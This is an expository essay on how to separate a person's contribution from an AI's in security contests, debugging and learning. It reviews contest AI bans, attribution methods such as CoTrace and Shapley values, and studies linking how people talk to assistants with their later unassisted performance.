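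Two existing formats work this way. In attack and defence contests, each team runs a copy of the same flawed service, tries to break into the other teams' copies and repairs its own. In "king of the hill" contests, teams submit programs or strategies that compete repeatedly, and earn points based on performance in each round. Debono criticises attack and defence for favouring large, well-prepared teams and letting players win by exploiting the scoring rules, and king of the hill for often punishing people who take longer to find a better solution.

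Debono also tried a new kind of puzzle, a shooting game in which teams had to work out how the software communicated and then write bots to beat one another. Debono thought the leaderboard reflected each team's effort well, but it is unclear how to do the same for cryptography or attacks on websites. Such a contest also allows AI, so even if it spreads out the teams' scores, it measures what they achieve with their tools, not what each player can do alone.

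Some contests try to measure that by banning AI. LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy* prohibits every form of generative AI, including automatic code completion. The RITSEC contest allowed players to ask an AI for general explanations but not to have it solve puzzles. According to an organiser's account, *ritsec 2026* (2026), the organisers disqualified just over 100 of about 800 teams. Most of the disqualified teams had submitted flags that an AI had evidently made up. The organisers also wrote puzzles that would take a good player 20 to 30 minutes and an AI almost no time, and questioned teams that solved them suspiciously fast.

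Of the 50 teams then ranked highest in the world on the website CTFtime, 36 played at RITSEC, and the organisers disqualified 28 of them. Many highly ranked teams clearly used AI even where the rules forbade it. But the organisers looked mainly at the top of the scoreboard, so the account doesn't show whether weaker teams cheated less.

A ban on AI is easier to enforce in person. Macaulay and colleagues describe a UK final where players used locked-down laptops that blocked even copy and paste, yet one competitor still reached an AI feature through a search page. Online qualifiers, which decide who reaches the finals, have far less protection. Organisers can also write puzzles that current AI cannot solve, but Macaulay and colleagues expect each design to last only a season or two, until someone publishes a solution and new models are trained on it.

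Separate rankings give honest players less reason to hide their use of AI. UMassCTF (2026) set identical puzzles in a regular division and an "Old Fashioned" one meant for human play. Organisers who do this could compare solve rates with and without AI, although people choose their own division and some may lie about how they played. KalmarCTF let players who declared little or no AI use appear on a separate scoreboard without prizes. The lack of prizes removed the motive for lying, but Macaulay and colleagues warn that few people enter a human-only division if it offers no reward. Xi, Shao and colleagues (2026) define three levels of AI autonomy for contests and note that educators still lack validated designs for contests that allow people to work with AI.

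### Hiring by contest rank

Contest rank was never a complete guide to who would be good at professional security testing. Include Security points out that a puzzle has one flag, whereas a professional tester searches a large system for an unknown number of flaws, decides which ones matter to the client and avoids damaging anything outside the agreed limits. A high rank used to show that the player could at least solve the puzzles, but a recruiter can no longer be sure of that if the rank comes from an open contest in 2026.

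Research on job applications suggests what happens when employers lose a signal like this. On Freelancer.com, workers apply for jobs in writing, and employers used to value applications carefully tailored to the job. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) used data from the site to build a model of hiring, then simulated a market in which AI had made written applications useless as a sign of ability. Employers in the simulation hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often than before and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. These figures come from a model of freelance work, so they do not predict how much recruiters in security will lose, but they show that good applicants can suffer when others can easily imitate them.

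Employers on the site also noticed that the signal had weakened. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the introduction of an AI tool for writing cover letters. The correlation between how well a letter fitted the job and whether the employer replied fell by 52%, and by more among experienced employers. Because the employers on the site allowed for the AI's help, this is evidence against the third premise of the argument about overstated skill, at least for them. If security recruiters do the same with contest ranks, they will be less likely to overrate Piet but will also give Hana less credit than she deserves.

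In the study by Cui and colleagues, employers relied more on applicants' work histories. A security recruiter could similarly give more weight to contest results from before agents became common, to ranks from finals where supervisors prevented the use of AI, or to an applicant's explanation of a solution. Old results favour people who were already competing a few years ago, because someone who learned security in 2026 has none, however good they are without AI.

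## Separating the person's work from the AI's

A recruiter learns more from an applicant's explanation of a solution if it separates the applicant's own work from the AI's. One way to do this is to go through a record of the work and note who did each step. Another is to compare how often the person alone, the AI alone and the two together solve the task. This comparison measures how much difference the person made, which the record may not show. Somebody can work hard on a task that the AI would have solved anyway, or make a single remark without which the AI would have failed.

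### Labelling the steps of a debugging session

Suppose Hana also looks after the software of an online shop. The program that adds up each day's sales sometimes gives a total that is too low, and she asks an AI assistant for help. The invented session has six steps:

| Step | What happened | Who did it |
|---|---|---|
| Framing the problem | Hana reports that the total is too low on some days and correct on others | Hana |
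| Forming hypotheses | The assistant suggests rounding errors. Hana thinks the gaps are too large for that and suspects that the program puts late orders on the wrong day | Both, but only Hana's hypothesis is right |
| Choosing a test | The assistant proposes comparing the total for one bad day with the full list of orders | Assistant |
| Running the test | The assistant writes a short script and runs it | Assistant |
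| Reading the result | The assistant reports that three orders are missing. Hana notices that all three came in after 11 p.m. | Both |
| Checking the fix | The assistant changes how the program assigns orders to days and confirms that the bad day is now correct. Hana asks it to check the day the clocks changed as well | Both |

Hana did one step alone, the assistant did two, and they shared three. The assistant also wrote all the code. You can't tell from either count that Hana had the idea that solved the problem. If Piet had pasted in the shop owner's complaint and accepted every suggestion, the owner would have framed the problem and the assistant would have done nearly everything else, and the repair might have been exactly the same.

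Even correct labels have limits, because a chat log contains only what Hana typed. It omits any hypothesis she dismissed in her head, and it is poor evidence of how hard she was thinking. It also doesn't show what she could have done herself. She may have left the script to the assistant because she can't write one or because she wanted to save ten minutes.

An idea can also come partly from the person and partly from the AI. Suppose the assistant mentioned, while explaining its repair, that clock changes often cause similar errors. In the table, Hana gets credit for asking for the extra check, but she might never have thought of it without that remark.

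### A campus contest with recorded chats

Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, labelled sessions from a 24-hour CTF on a university campus. Of the 95 competitors, 41 joined the study. Most were undergraduates, and 17 had never played in a CTF before. The 17 puzzles were new, so nobody could look up a published solution. Participants used a chat assistant that ran Anthropic's Claude models and recorded every exchange, which gave the researchers 2,299 messages from 38 people.

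Before the contest, 80% of participants expected to work with the AI by trial and error. About 60% expected to refine ideas with it, a similar share expected to ask it for confirmation, and 41% expected to reject some of its suggestions. In practice they mostly delegated, and the most common approach was to paste in the whole puzzle with a short instruction such as "solve this". Delegation had a prevalence of 38% in the chats, compared with an average of 16% for refining ideas, seeking confirmation and rejecting suggestions.

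The survey figures count people, whereas the chat figures measure how often a typical participant did something, so the two are not directly comparable. For example, someone who planned to reject bad suggestions and did so once would have kept to the plan. Even so, delegation was clearly far more common than the participants had expected.

Most players had also said they preferred to understand a command fully before running it. But the median time from the assistant suggesting a command or some code to the player reporting the output was 23 seconds, including the time it took to run. Players rejected fewer than 1% of these suggestions. When the assistant proposed a next step and the player simply approved it, the median time between the proposal and the approval was 14 seconds. The person who wrote the puzzles read some of the logs and thought players were often just passing text between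 the AI and the computer.

This is good evidence that players let the assistant choose most of the steps, but weaker evidence that they didn't understand the steps. An experienced player can read a one-line command in a few seconds, but hardly a long script. If someone disliked a command and typed a different one, the log would probably not show a rejection. Participants with a lot of security knowledge also tended to run commands straight away, so speed alone cannot distinguish a novice like Piet from an expert.

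Experts differed more clearly in what they told the assistant. They explained what they thought was going on in the puzzle and which directions seemed promising. They also gave it information it couldn't otherwise have had, such as selected error messages and details of their computer. One high-scoring team, for example, reported that a server seemed to be delaying its replies on purpose, while a lower-scoring team mostly pasted in output with little comment. These observations come from one expert's reading of six players' logs, so they describe what expertise can add better than they estimate how often it does.

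Players who knew little about security often got stuck on harder puzzles and kept pursuing the same wrong idea. In the lowest-scoring teams, 23% of requests to solve a whole puzzle led to another request to solve the same puzzle. But one participant with no security experience kept asking the assistant for explanations and used them to give it new tasks, rather as Esme did. That participant finished second among the complete beginners.

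Lower-scoring teams also handed over larger tasks as the contest went on. Higher-scoring teams tended to delegate whole puzzles at the start, perhaps to collect easy points, and then broke the harder ones into smaller tasks. A strong player could therefore look like Piet in a log that covers only the first hour.

Tang and colleagues conclude that experience with AI can partly make up for a lack of security knowledge. Among participants who reported little security expertise but a lot of AI experience, 64% reached intermediate or high scores. Of those who reported neither, 85% solved at most one puzzle. However, the study measured AI experience by how many security puzzles people said they had solved with AI before. Solving those puzzles may also have taught them some security, so the comparison doesn't cleanly separate skill at working with AI from a person's own security skill.

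It can be just as hard to say who caused a failure. Players complained of faulty reasoning and invented facts, and they expected less of AI after the contest than before it. But the AI made errors more often in the chats of people with little AI experience than in those of experts (42% against 17%). Tang and colleagues think poor instructions caused much of the trouble.

One researcher labelled all the chats, then relabelled 50 of them three weeks later. The two sets of labels agreed fairly well, which shows that the labelling was consistent but not that it was correct.

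*AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from contests in which teams had to use AI and submit complete records of how they found each flag. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sorted 48 conversations between players and AI systems by who led the work. In 29 of them (60%), the AI found the flaw and planned the solution. In only one, the person did the planning and used the AI mainly to carry it out. The AI-led conversations lasted fewer than two exchanges on average, while those in which both sides reasoned about the problem lasted about ten. Human reviewers agreed with GPT-5.2 on 12 of the 15 conversations they checked. Because the rules required players to use AI, their heavy dependence on it is weak evidence of what they would have done by choice.

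The organisers also used the records to catch flags of doubtful origin. One script did several correct calculations, then printed a flag that somebody had typed into it beforehand, so the organisers gave no points for the puzzle. They rejected another attempt, which was meant to be fully autonomous, because a person had told the agent which weaknesses to exploit. The flag was correct, but nobody could tell which steps the agent would have discovered without the hints. Teams that mixed human and autonomous work had to mark where the work switched from one to the other.

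### Scoring influence as well as actions

Step labels handle direct contributions best. They easily miss the kind of influence that the assistant's remark about clock changes had on Hana. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, built CoTrace to capture both. It uses language models to analyse a conversation in four stages:

1. It splits each message into small actions, such as a request, a suggestion or a piece of code. It labels each action as shaping the goal, executing it or neither.
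2. It lists the requirements that the result has to meet. A requirement must be something a reviewer can check with a yes or no.
3. It scores how strongly each action influenced each requirement. An action that directly states, changes or fulfils the requirement gets 4 or 5. One that only provides helpful context gets 1 to 3, and an unrelated action gets 0.
4. It adds up the scores for each participant and role.

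The formula for the last stage is:

M(p, ρ, r) = Σ 1[role(a) = ρ] · I(a → r), summed over all actions a by participant p

Here ρ is the role (shaping or executing), r is the requirement and I(a → r) is the influence score. The bracketed term is 1 if the action has role ρ and 0 otherwise, so the formula adds up a participant's influence in that role.

One requirement in Hana's session is that the total must be right on the day the clocks change. Her request for that check might score 5 for shaping, and the assistant's earlier remark might score 2. Hana would then have done 5/7 (71%) of the shaping and the assistant 29%. If the assistant's code scored 5 for executing and Hana wrote no code, the assistant would have done all of the executing.

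Kim and colleagues applied CoTrace to 638 real conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. Across the four kinds of task, people did 75–89% of the shaping and the AI did 96–99% of the executing. The AI rarely set the overall aim but contributed more as goals became more specific. In data analysis, it introduced 47% of the individual requirements.

The figures for shaping don't measure the human share of the thinking. When Piet pastes in an exercise and asks for the flag, CoTrace would probably credit him with setting the goal, although whoever wrote the exercise set it. The figures could also understate a person's thinking in debugging. Hana's most important contribution was her hypothesis about late orders, but it is an explanation of the fault and not a condition that the repaired program must meet, so CoTrace would count it only as far as it influenced such a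 condition.

The scores also depend on how much the AI writes about what it is doing. In simulated sessions, assistants that had to send a message before using a tool contributed 43% of the requirements, compared with 25% for assistants that could act without one. Kim and colleagues think the messages gave the AI more opportunities to shape the goals. That may be true, but CoTrace recognises only goals stated in the conversation, so an agent that makes the same choices in its code without mentioning them will seem to have shaped less.

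To test whether such an analysis changes people's view of their own work, Kim and colleagues had ten people plan one trip with an AI and another with a human partner. The participants rated each side's contribution to the AI session on a five-point scale before and after seeing the CoTrace analysis of their chat. Their average rating of their own part in the execution fell by 1.8 points, and their average rating of the AI's part rose by 0.5.

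Ratings of how much the AI had shaped the goals changed by 1.6 points on average, but some rose and others fell, so the net change averaged −0.4. Nine of the ten participants said they had noticed something new. One agreed with the finished plan but said, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions".

Kim and colleagues take these changes as evidence that users misjudge their part in AI-assisted work. The study shows that people's opinions are easy to change, but not that the new opinions were more accurate, because it had no independent measure of who contributed what. They acknowledge that some participants may simply have adjusted their ratings towards the numbers on the screen. All ten participants were frequent AI users doing a familiar kind of task.

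In a separate trial, two graduate students acted as teaching assistants and reviewed the AI chats of two students who had done the same assignment. After using CoTrace, they changed three of their four estimates of how much a student had relied on AI. They largely agreed on how the students had used AI, but one gave a student a mark of 0 and the other left the same student's mark at 100. Even with a perfect record of who did what, they would still have had to decide how much credit to give.

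### What each partner achieves alone

Comparing a person's results with and without an AI, as Riedl and Weidmann did, shows how much the AI helps the person. To find out how much the person helps the AI, a researcher also needs to know what the AI can do alone.

Alongside the campus contest, Tang and colleagues ran four AI agents on the same 17 puzzles, trying each agent with three Claude models and allowing up to three attempts per puzzle. The best combination of agent and model solved 12 puzzles and scored 4,900 of the 7,700 points, which would have put it second among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost about $95.

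The agent's developers then worked with it on the five puzzles it had failed. Together they solved two, which raised the score to 5,700, enough for first place. In one of the two, the agent kept trying to open a program that needed a graphical display, which its computer didn't have. A person told it to study the program's code instead, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and prompted it to look at more of the code, while the agent did the rest of the work.

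Those three interventions were a tiny part of the work, so a count of steps would give the person almost no credit for them, even though they may have decided the outcome. It is hard to be sure they did, because the developers already knew which puzzles the agent had failed, and nobody gave it another try without help to see whether that would have been enough.

Most of the human teams scored lower than the best agent, even though they could use the same models. The agent could run commands and react to the output by itself, whereas people using the chat assistant usually had to run the commands and report back, so the lower scores don't show that people made the AI worse. Tang and colleagues conclude that the players' vague instructions and missing context often limited the results more than the models did. But the study had no comparison group without AI, so it cannot show how much the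 assistant helped the players.

The results of "the AI alone" also reflect a good deal of human work. Using the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the four agents scored from 900 to 4,900 points. Much of the difference seems to come from design choices, such as whether the agent could install and use ordinary software or had only a fixed set of tools. The choice of model also mattered, since the best agent scored only 1,100 points with the weakest model. A person who adds a lot to one AI system may therefore add nothing to another.

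Xi and colleagues compared levels of autonomy directly. In the main part of their 2025 contest, which had 16 puzzles, teams chose how to work:

| How the team worked | Teams | Average puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| People directed the AI step by step | 17 | 2.7 |
| An agent worked without human help | 2 | 5.5 |
| People and agents shared the work | 3 | 7.7 |

Two agent teams and three mixed teams are far too few to establish a pattern, but agents appeared to do better than people using a chatbot, and people helping an agent better still. The mixed teams had their largest lead on the single puzzle in the miscellaneous category, which all three of them solved, compared with one of the two agent teams and three of the 17 step-by-step teams. In reverse engineering, the mixed teams solved 44% of the puzzles on average, the step-by-step teams 12% and the agents none. Xi and colleagues warn that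 the teams able to build an agent probably had more experience to begin with, so the results may reflect that experience as much as the teams' methods.

Two Hack The Box contests each lack a comparison needed to separate a person's work from the AI's. Kearns and colleagues report that eight teams of AI agents competed against 403 human teams in April 2025. Five of the eight solved 19 of the 20 puzzles, and the best finished just outside the top 20. That contest compared AI agents with people but didn't measure how the two perform together. The November 2025 contest compared people without AI to people supervising agents. Among teams that solved at least one puzzle, Hack The Box reports average solve rates of 16% without AI and 27% with it. Without results for the same agents working unsupervised, nobody can tell how much the supervisors contributed to the 27%.

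In Hack The Box's contest for corporate teams, the median solve came about 26 hours after the start in 2024 and less than 14 hours after it in 2026. The company notes that the puzzles, the entrants and their preparation changed over that time along with the tools, so comparing the two years doesn't separate people's work from the AI's. A better test would have people attempt comparable puzzles alone and with an AI, and run the same AI on those puzzles by itself.

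### Dividing a joint result

Suppose a study did collect all three results and found that, on similar debugging tasks, a person alone succeeds 20% of the time, an AI alone 60% and the two together 75%. The person adds 15 percentage points to what the AI achieves alone, and the AI adds 55 to what the person achieves alone. These add up to 70, leaving 5 of the 75 points unassigned.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides all 75 points between the partners. Each partner's share is the average of what they add when they join the task, taken over every possible order of joining. With two partners there are two orders. If the person joins first, they raise the success rate from 0 to 20%, a gain of 20 points. If they join second, they raise it from 60% to 75%, a gain of 15, so their share is 17.5 points. The AI adds 60 points when it joins first and 55 when it joins second,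 so its share is 57.5. The two shares add up to 75.

As a formula, with v for the success rate, the person's share is:

φ(person) = ½ [v(person) − v(nobody)] + ½ [v(both) − v(AI)]

In debugging, v(nobody) is 0 because the bug remains if nobody works on it. In a multiple-choice test, v(nobody) could be the expected score from guessing.

*Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026) lists four properties that make the method attractive. The shares add up to the joint result, partners who make the same difference get the same share, a partner who never makes any difference gets nothing, and each partner's share for two tasks combined equals the sum of their shares for each task. According to *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025), no other way of dividing the result satisfies all four conditions for a fair division.

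Now suppose the developer improves the AI, which succeeds 75% of the time alone, while the person's own rate and the joint rate stay the same:

| AI's success rate alone | Person's gain when joining first | Person's gain when joining second | Person's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 points | 15 points | 17.5 points |
| 75% | 20 points | 0 points | 10 points |

The person's share has fallen from 17.5 points to 10, even if they typed the same messages and had the same ideas in both cases, because it depends on the AI as well as on them. The relevant figure for judging their own skill is the 20% they achieve alone, which hasn't changed.

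The share also doesn't describe how someone worked. Suppose an AI solves 90% of a set of exercises with or without Piet, and all Piet does is paste in the text. If he is a novice who could solve none of them alone, his Shapley share is 0. If he is an expert who could solve 90% alone, his share is 45 points, half of the total, even though his logs could be identical to the novice's.

A person can receive a positive share even when they make the result worse. If the AI succeeds 75% of the time alone, the person 20%, and the two together 65%, the person adds 20 points when joining first and subtracts 10 when joining second. Their share is the average, 5 points. This could easily happen in practice, since people often do worse with an AI than the AI would alone.

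How much two partners achieve together depends on how much their knowledge overlaps. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) illustrates this with a disease that affects 0.1% of people. A human and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. When only one of them has examined a patient, a flag means a 6.5% chance of disease. On the same figures, flags from both would raise the chance to 83% if their mistakes are independent. If the AI always makes the same judgement as the human, its flag adds nothing. A more accurate AI may therefore improve the joint result less than a weaker one that notices different things. Similarly, Hana is most useful when she recognises faults that her assistant tends to miss.

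Calculating Shapley shares requires results from each partner working alone, which an employer will rarely have. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how to derive shares from the record of the work instead. In theory, these shares match the Shapley shares when the partners solve separate parts of a problem that don't affect one another. Debugging is seldom like that, because the hypothesis determines which test is worth running and the result determines the next hypothesis. If Hana had not suspected the late orders, the assistant might have spent the session on rounding errors.

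Another approach is to measure how well the AI's output predicts what finally happens. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) defines the human share of responsibility as the proportion of the uncertainty about the final action that remains once the automated system's part is known:

Resp(Z) = H(Z | system) / H(Z)

Z is the final action and H is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. If Piet runs every command the assistant suggests, anyone who knows the suggestions can predict what he will do, so his share is 0. The players in the campus contest, who rejected fewer than 1% of suggested commands, would get a low share for that part of the work. But someone who checks every command and finds them all correct would also get 0, so the measure can't distinguish checking from blind acceptance unless the AI makes mistakes.

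Like the Shapley shares in the example, this measure describes an average over many occasions. Someone who usually contributes little may still have been decisive in the one event that an employer or investigator cares about. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) therefore proposes separate measures for a single past event.

### Why a single percentage misleads

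In *From Formulation to Articulation*, Tian and Narayanan (2026) consider whether mathematicians who use AI should report a percentage split between human and machine. They think the split would be very hard to calculate and also unnecessary. It can change depending on whether it measures time spent, amount of text, number of steps, originality or importance, so a percentage has no stable meaning without a stated measure. Contributions also depend on one another. For example, a person might reduce a problem to a simpler one, have the AI prove a result about the simpler problem, and then use that result to finish the proof.

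Hana's session supports this. She wrote none of the code, did one of the six steps alone and came up with the only hypothesis that turned out to be right. An employer would learn very little from hearing that she did 10% of the work, or 70%.

Some numbers are still useful despite the objection. In the Shapley example, an employer deciding whether to pay somebody to work alongside an AI would want to know that the person adds 15 points. Someone deciding whether to buy the AI would want to know that it adds 55, and an examiner certifying the person's own skill would want to know that they achieve 20% alone. The person's 17.5-point share is the average of the 15 and the 20. It may be a fair way to divide credit, but it isn't the figure that any of these three people need.

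For most purposes, a short description of the work is more useful. Tian and Narayanan recommend that researchers report separately who formulated the problem, how the AI helped solve it, who checked the result and who wrote the explanation. Researchers should also name the important parts that came from the AI where they can. Even a short step deserves a prominent mention if it removed the main obstacle. Checking an idea is different from having it, so a proof produced by an AI is still the AI's work after a mathematician confirms it.

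The same approach works for debugging and security testing, using the six steps from Hana's session instead of the stages of a proof. The description should also include the AI model's name and whether it could run commands itself, because the agents' scores in the campus contest varied widely with the model and the software around it.

Ye (2026) points out in *When No One Owns the Judgment* that a record can show where a judgement came from but not whether anybody is prepared to defend it. Ye suggests that institutions identify the decisions for which a person must be able to explain the reasoning, answer challenges and correct mistakes. For a program that a shop relies on, one such decision would be that the repair is safe to use.

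Hana could write that she doubted the assistant's first explanation and then suspected the late orders. The assistant chose and ran the test and wrote the repair. She asked for the check on the clock change after the assistant mentioned the problem. She can explain why the repair works, but she hasn't read the test script. Piet could write that he passed on the owner's complaint, accepted the assistant's changes and checked only that the next day's total looked right. An employer would learn far more from these statements than from a percentage, but still wouldn't know whether Hana could have written the script herself.

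Such statements rely on people remembering their part correctly and reporting it honestly. The campus players did not work with the AI as they had expected, and some of the travel planners changed their minds about who had done what, so attaching the log, where one exists, helps. Honesty may be harder to secure. Ye cites interviews in Chinese newsrooms, where journalists often hid their AI use because colleagues might take it as a sign of laziness or poor editorial standards. If employers mark applicants down for every mention of AI, Hana has good reason to leave the assistant out of her account.

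## Signs of how much the person was thinking

An employer could learn a good deal from Hana's account and the attached log about what she contributed to the repair. How hard she was thinking is a separate question. She might have thought hard for an hour about a mistaken theory involving refunds and contributed nothing, while the assistant found the fault by itself. A person can also contribute a lot with little thought. In the campus contest, the person who told a stuck agent to study a program's code may have decided the outcome with a hint that an expert could have come up with in seconds.

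Hana's contributions matter for dividing up credit or pay, but her thinking is more relevant to what she is likely to learn from working this way. Researchers can't observe thinking directly, so they infer it from things they can record, such as questionnaire answers, delays, sentences or brain signals.

One way to check the inference is to test whether the measure predicts how well people later do similar tasks without AI. If high scorers do no better than low scorers, the measure doesn't help in judging skill. Researchers have to compare people who started out about equally able, since skilled people may score high and do well later simply because they were already skilled. A measure can record effort accurately and still fail this check, because people sometimes think hard about the wrong thing. Such a measure might be useful for studying fatigue, but not for judging what somebody can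 do alone.

### Asking people how hard they thought

The simplest way to find out how much people were thinking is to ask them. Researchers studying all kinds of work use the NASA-TLX questionnaire, in which people rate a task's mental demand and their effort, frustration and success. Engagement scales cover attention and depth of thought more specifically.

In Georgiou's (2025) *ChatGPT produces more "lazy" thinkers*, 40 current and former language students wrote a short argument. Half of them, chosen at random, could use ChatGPT, and the other half worked alone. Afterwards they rated their engagement on a five-point scale, using four statements about their effort, focus and strategy. The ChatGPT group averaged 2.95 and the other group 4.19.

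That is a large difference, but part of it may come from the wording. One of the statements was "I put effort into thinking through the problem myself". People who had let ChatGPT draft half the text could truthfully give that a low rating even if they had thought carefully about the draft. The four ratings agreed closely, but people who wanted to look diligent would have raised all four. Georgiou acknowledges that people may misjudge their own thinking or give the answer that makes them look good. The participants took no later test without AI, so the study can't show whether the ratings predict how well people perform without it.

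### Time, clicks and edits

A computer can record how long someone spends on a problem without relying on their honesty. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3.2 million records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform, from 2015 to 2025. It compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require them to work with a plot on the screen.

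In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. It fell by 31% in high school and 9% in middle school, with no detectable change in Grade 5. In a separate placement test, students also became quicker at word problems, but only when unsupervised. That pattern is hard to explain except by students using AI.

The students' knowledge seems to have suffered as well. In supervised placement tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems (plausible range 2% to 44%). If 70% of students would have got a question right before, a 25% fall in the odds would reduce that to about 64%. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%.

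This is good evidence about students as a group, but weaker evidence that time measures one student's thinking, because the study times and the test answers come from separate datasets. Nobody checked whether the students who hurried were the ones who later forgot. An individual's time is also easy to misread. The campus players who ran a command and reported back within 23 seconds included experts, and a slow answer may only mean that the person took a break.

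Survey results differ from the ALEKS records. Rismanchian and colleagues cite large surveys in which high-school students reported little or no more cheating after ChatGPT's release than before. Students may have hidden some cheating. The survey questions were also about dishonesty, so a student who sees nothing wrong with pasting homework into ChatGPT could honestly answer no.

Other researchers measure reliance by watching what people do with the AI's advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such work, warns that people's own assessments do not necessarily capture how they actually rely on AI. Two of the measures it covers start from an answer the person gives before seeing the advice:

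- *Relative AI reliance* covers cases in which the person was wrong and the AI was right. It is the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- *Relative self-reliance* covers cases in which the person was right and the AI was wrong. It is the share in which the person kept the right answer.

Piet, who accepts everything, would score 100% for AI reliance and 0% for self-reliance. Someone who could always tell good advice from bad would score 100% for both. These scores measure judgement better than effort, because an expert may spot a bad suggestion with little effort.

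*Offloading Score* (2026) estimates reliance by comparing what people did with other ways of doing the same task, then compares that estimate with what they said about their reliance. One group relied heavily on the AI and remembered little about the system they had built. In four of that group's seven survey answers, people said they could have done the task alone and had used the tool out of habit or to save time. In later interviews, some said they had not known that certain features were in their program. Another group relied on the AI moderately or heavily and remembered the system well. People can therefore rely heavily on AI while still paying attention, and those who could do a task alone may not have followed what the AI did.

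A chat log contains the AI's answer but not what the person did with it, so *RelianceScope* (2026) also uses the history of changes to the student's own work. This can reveal whether the student pasted the answer in or reworked it. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) looks for patterns of behaviour associated with relying too much on an AI.

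Repeated requests are harder to interpret, because somebody who asks the same thing three times may be struggling to understand or may have received three bad answers. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (Wang, Bilal and Zaman, 2026) used them as a sign of difficulty in more than 84,000 conversations about money and health, but did not treat them as a direct measure of mental load.

### Thinking aloud in two board games

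The most direct test of what people write to an assistant comes from Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*. Their participants solved a puzzle from a board game with an assistant, then similar puzzles without it. In one experiment, 139 people played Connect Four, in which players drop counters into columns to make a line of four. In the other, 111 people played Othello, in which players trap lines of the opponent's discs to turn them over. Another 100 played Othello without AI throughout. The experiments had three stages:

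1. Each player made a first move alone and rated their confidence in it.
2. The assistant, which ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then became available. The researchers supplied it with the best next move each time, so that its advice would vary little in quality. They told it to act as a coach but allowed it to give the answer to anyone who asked.
3. The player solved one more Connect Four puzzle or two more Othello puzzles alone. These called for similar strategies but had different best opening moves.

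The last stage tested *near transfer*, or applying what one has learned to a new problem of the same kind. The Connect Four score was the number of best moves, from 0 to 3. The Othello score was the player's final number of discs, out of 64, averaged over the two puzzles.

Three language models labelled the messages. For example, saying that a move would set up a diagonal counted as thinking aloud, and asking "What should I do now?" counted as requesting a solution. The models' labels agreed very well with a human coder's for solution requests, but less well for thinking aloud (0.62 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the measure of thinking aloud contains more error.

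In Othello, players who thought aloud in a larger share of their messages did better later without the assistant (a correlation of +0.36), while those who more often asked for solutions did worse (−0.22). The link with thinking aloud was weaker in Connect Four (+0.18).

The result for solution requests needs some caution. Players who asked for solutions more often tended to think aloud less, and once Li and colleagues accounted for thinking aloud, solution requests no longer had a clear link with later play. Successful Connect Four players also asked for solutions, but they included their own reasoning in an average of 8.6% of those requests, compared with 1.4% for less successful players. Asking for a solution may therefore be less of a problem than asking without having thought about it first.

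While the assistant was available, however, players who asked for solutions more often finished the Othello puzzle with more discs (+0.38), and thinking aloud made no clear difference. Those who did better with the assistant tended to do worse without it (−0.31), so in this experiment a good assisted result was slight evidence that a player was less skilled. This is less surprising given that the assistant gave the best move to anyone who asked.

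Two players show how widely the results could differ. One asked "where?!" and then "now?" four times, finishing the conversation in 68 seconds. This player narrowly won the assisted puzzle with 33 discs but averaged only 24 alone. The other never asked for a solution but asked about principles, such as whether denying the opponent corners mattered more than denying edges. That player lost the assisted puzzle with 19 discs, then averaged 36 alone, tying for the highest score in the study.

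A third player shows how the measure can mislead. 30% of this player's messages were labeled as thinking aloud, but many of the player's questions were about how sure the assistant was, not about the position on the board. The player won with 41 discs and then averaged 26 when playing alone, below the median of 28.5.

### Whether thinking aloud caused the better play

Li and colleagues did not tell anyone to think aloud or to keep quiet, so their results are correlations. People who were already good at the game, or who paid closer attention to the board, might have explained themselves more and also played better later.

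To account for prior ability, the researchers excluded people who called themselves skilled players and anyone who made the right first move and was confident in it. They then adjusted the results for three measures taken before the assistant became available: whether the first move was right, how confident the player was in it, and how the player rated their own skill. None of the three was clearly linked to thinking aloud, and adjusting for them hardly changed the result in either game.

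That is not reassuring, because the three measures were poor. Among the 100 people who played Othello without AI, neither a correct first move nor confidence nor self-rated skill predicted success on the two later puzzles. Excluding the strongest players also left less variation for the measures to detect. Li and colleagues accept that a general habit of attending closely to the board could still explain the link. They suggest testing this by giving players a full puzzle before the assistant appears and randomly assigning some players to think aloud.

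Researchers ran a controlled test of how a player's wording affects the assistant's replies. They rewrote real messages asking about a particular move as plain requests for the best move, and left everything else unchanged. The share of replies that gave the answer rose from 46% to 94%. So people who ask for the answer get less chance to work it out themselves, but the test can't show whether they learn less.

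Overall, the Othello players who had used the assistant did no better on the later puzzles than those who never had it. But those who thought aloud in at least 40% of their messages finished with 1.8 more discs per game than the players without AI. They may have learned from the assistant, or they may have been more attentive all along. The later puzzles followed immediately, so the study doesn't show how long any advantage lasted.

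### The ICAP scale

The single label "thinking aloud" covers everything from a passing remark to a careful argument. In 2014, the education researchers Michelene Chi and Ruth Wylie set out ICAP, a scale with four levels: passive, active, constructive and interactive. Their theory is that people learn more deeply as they move up the scale.

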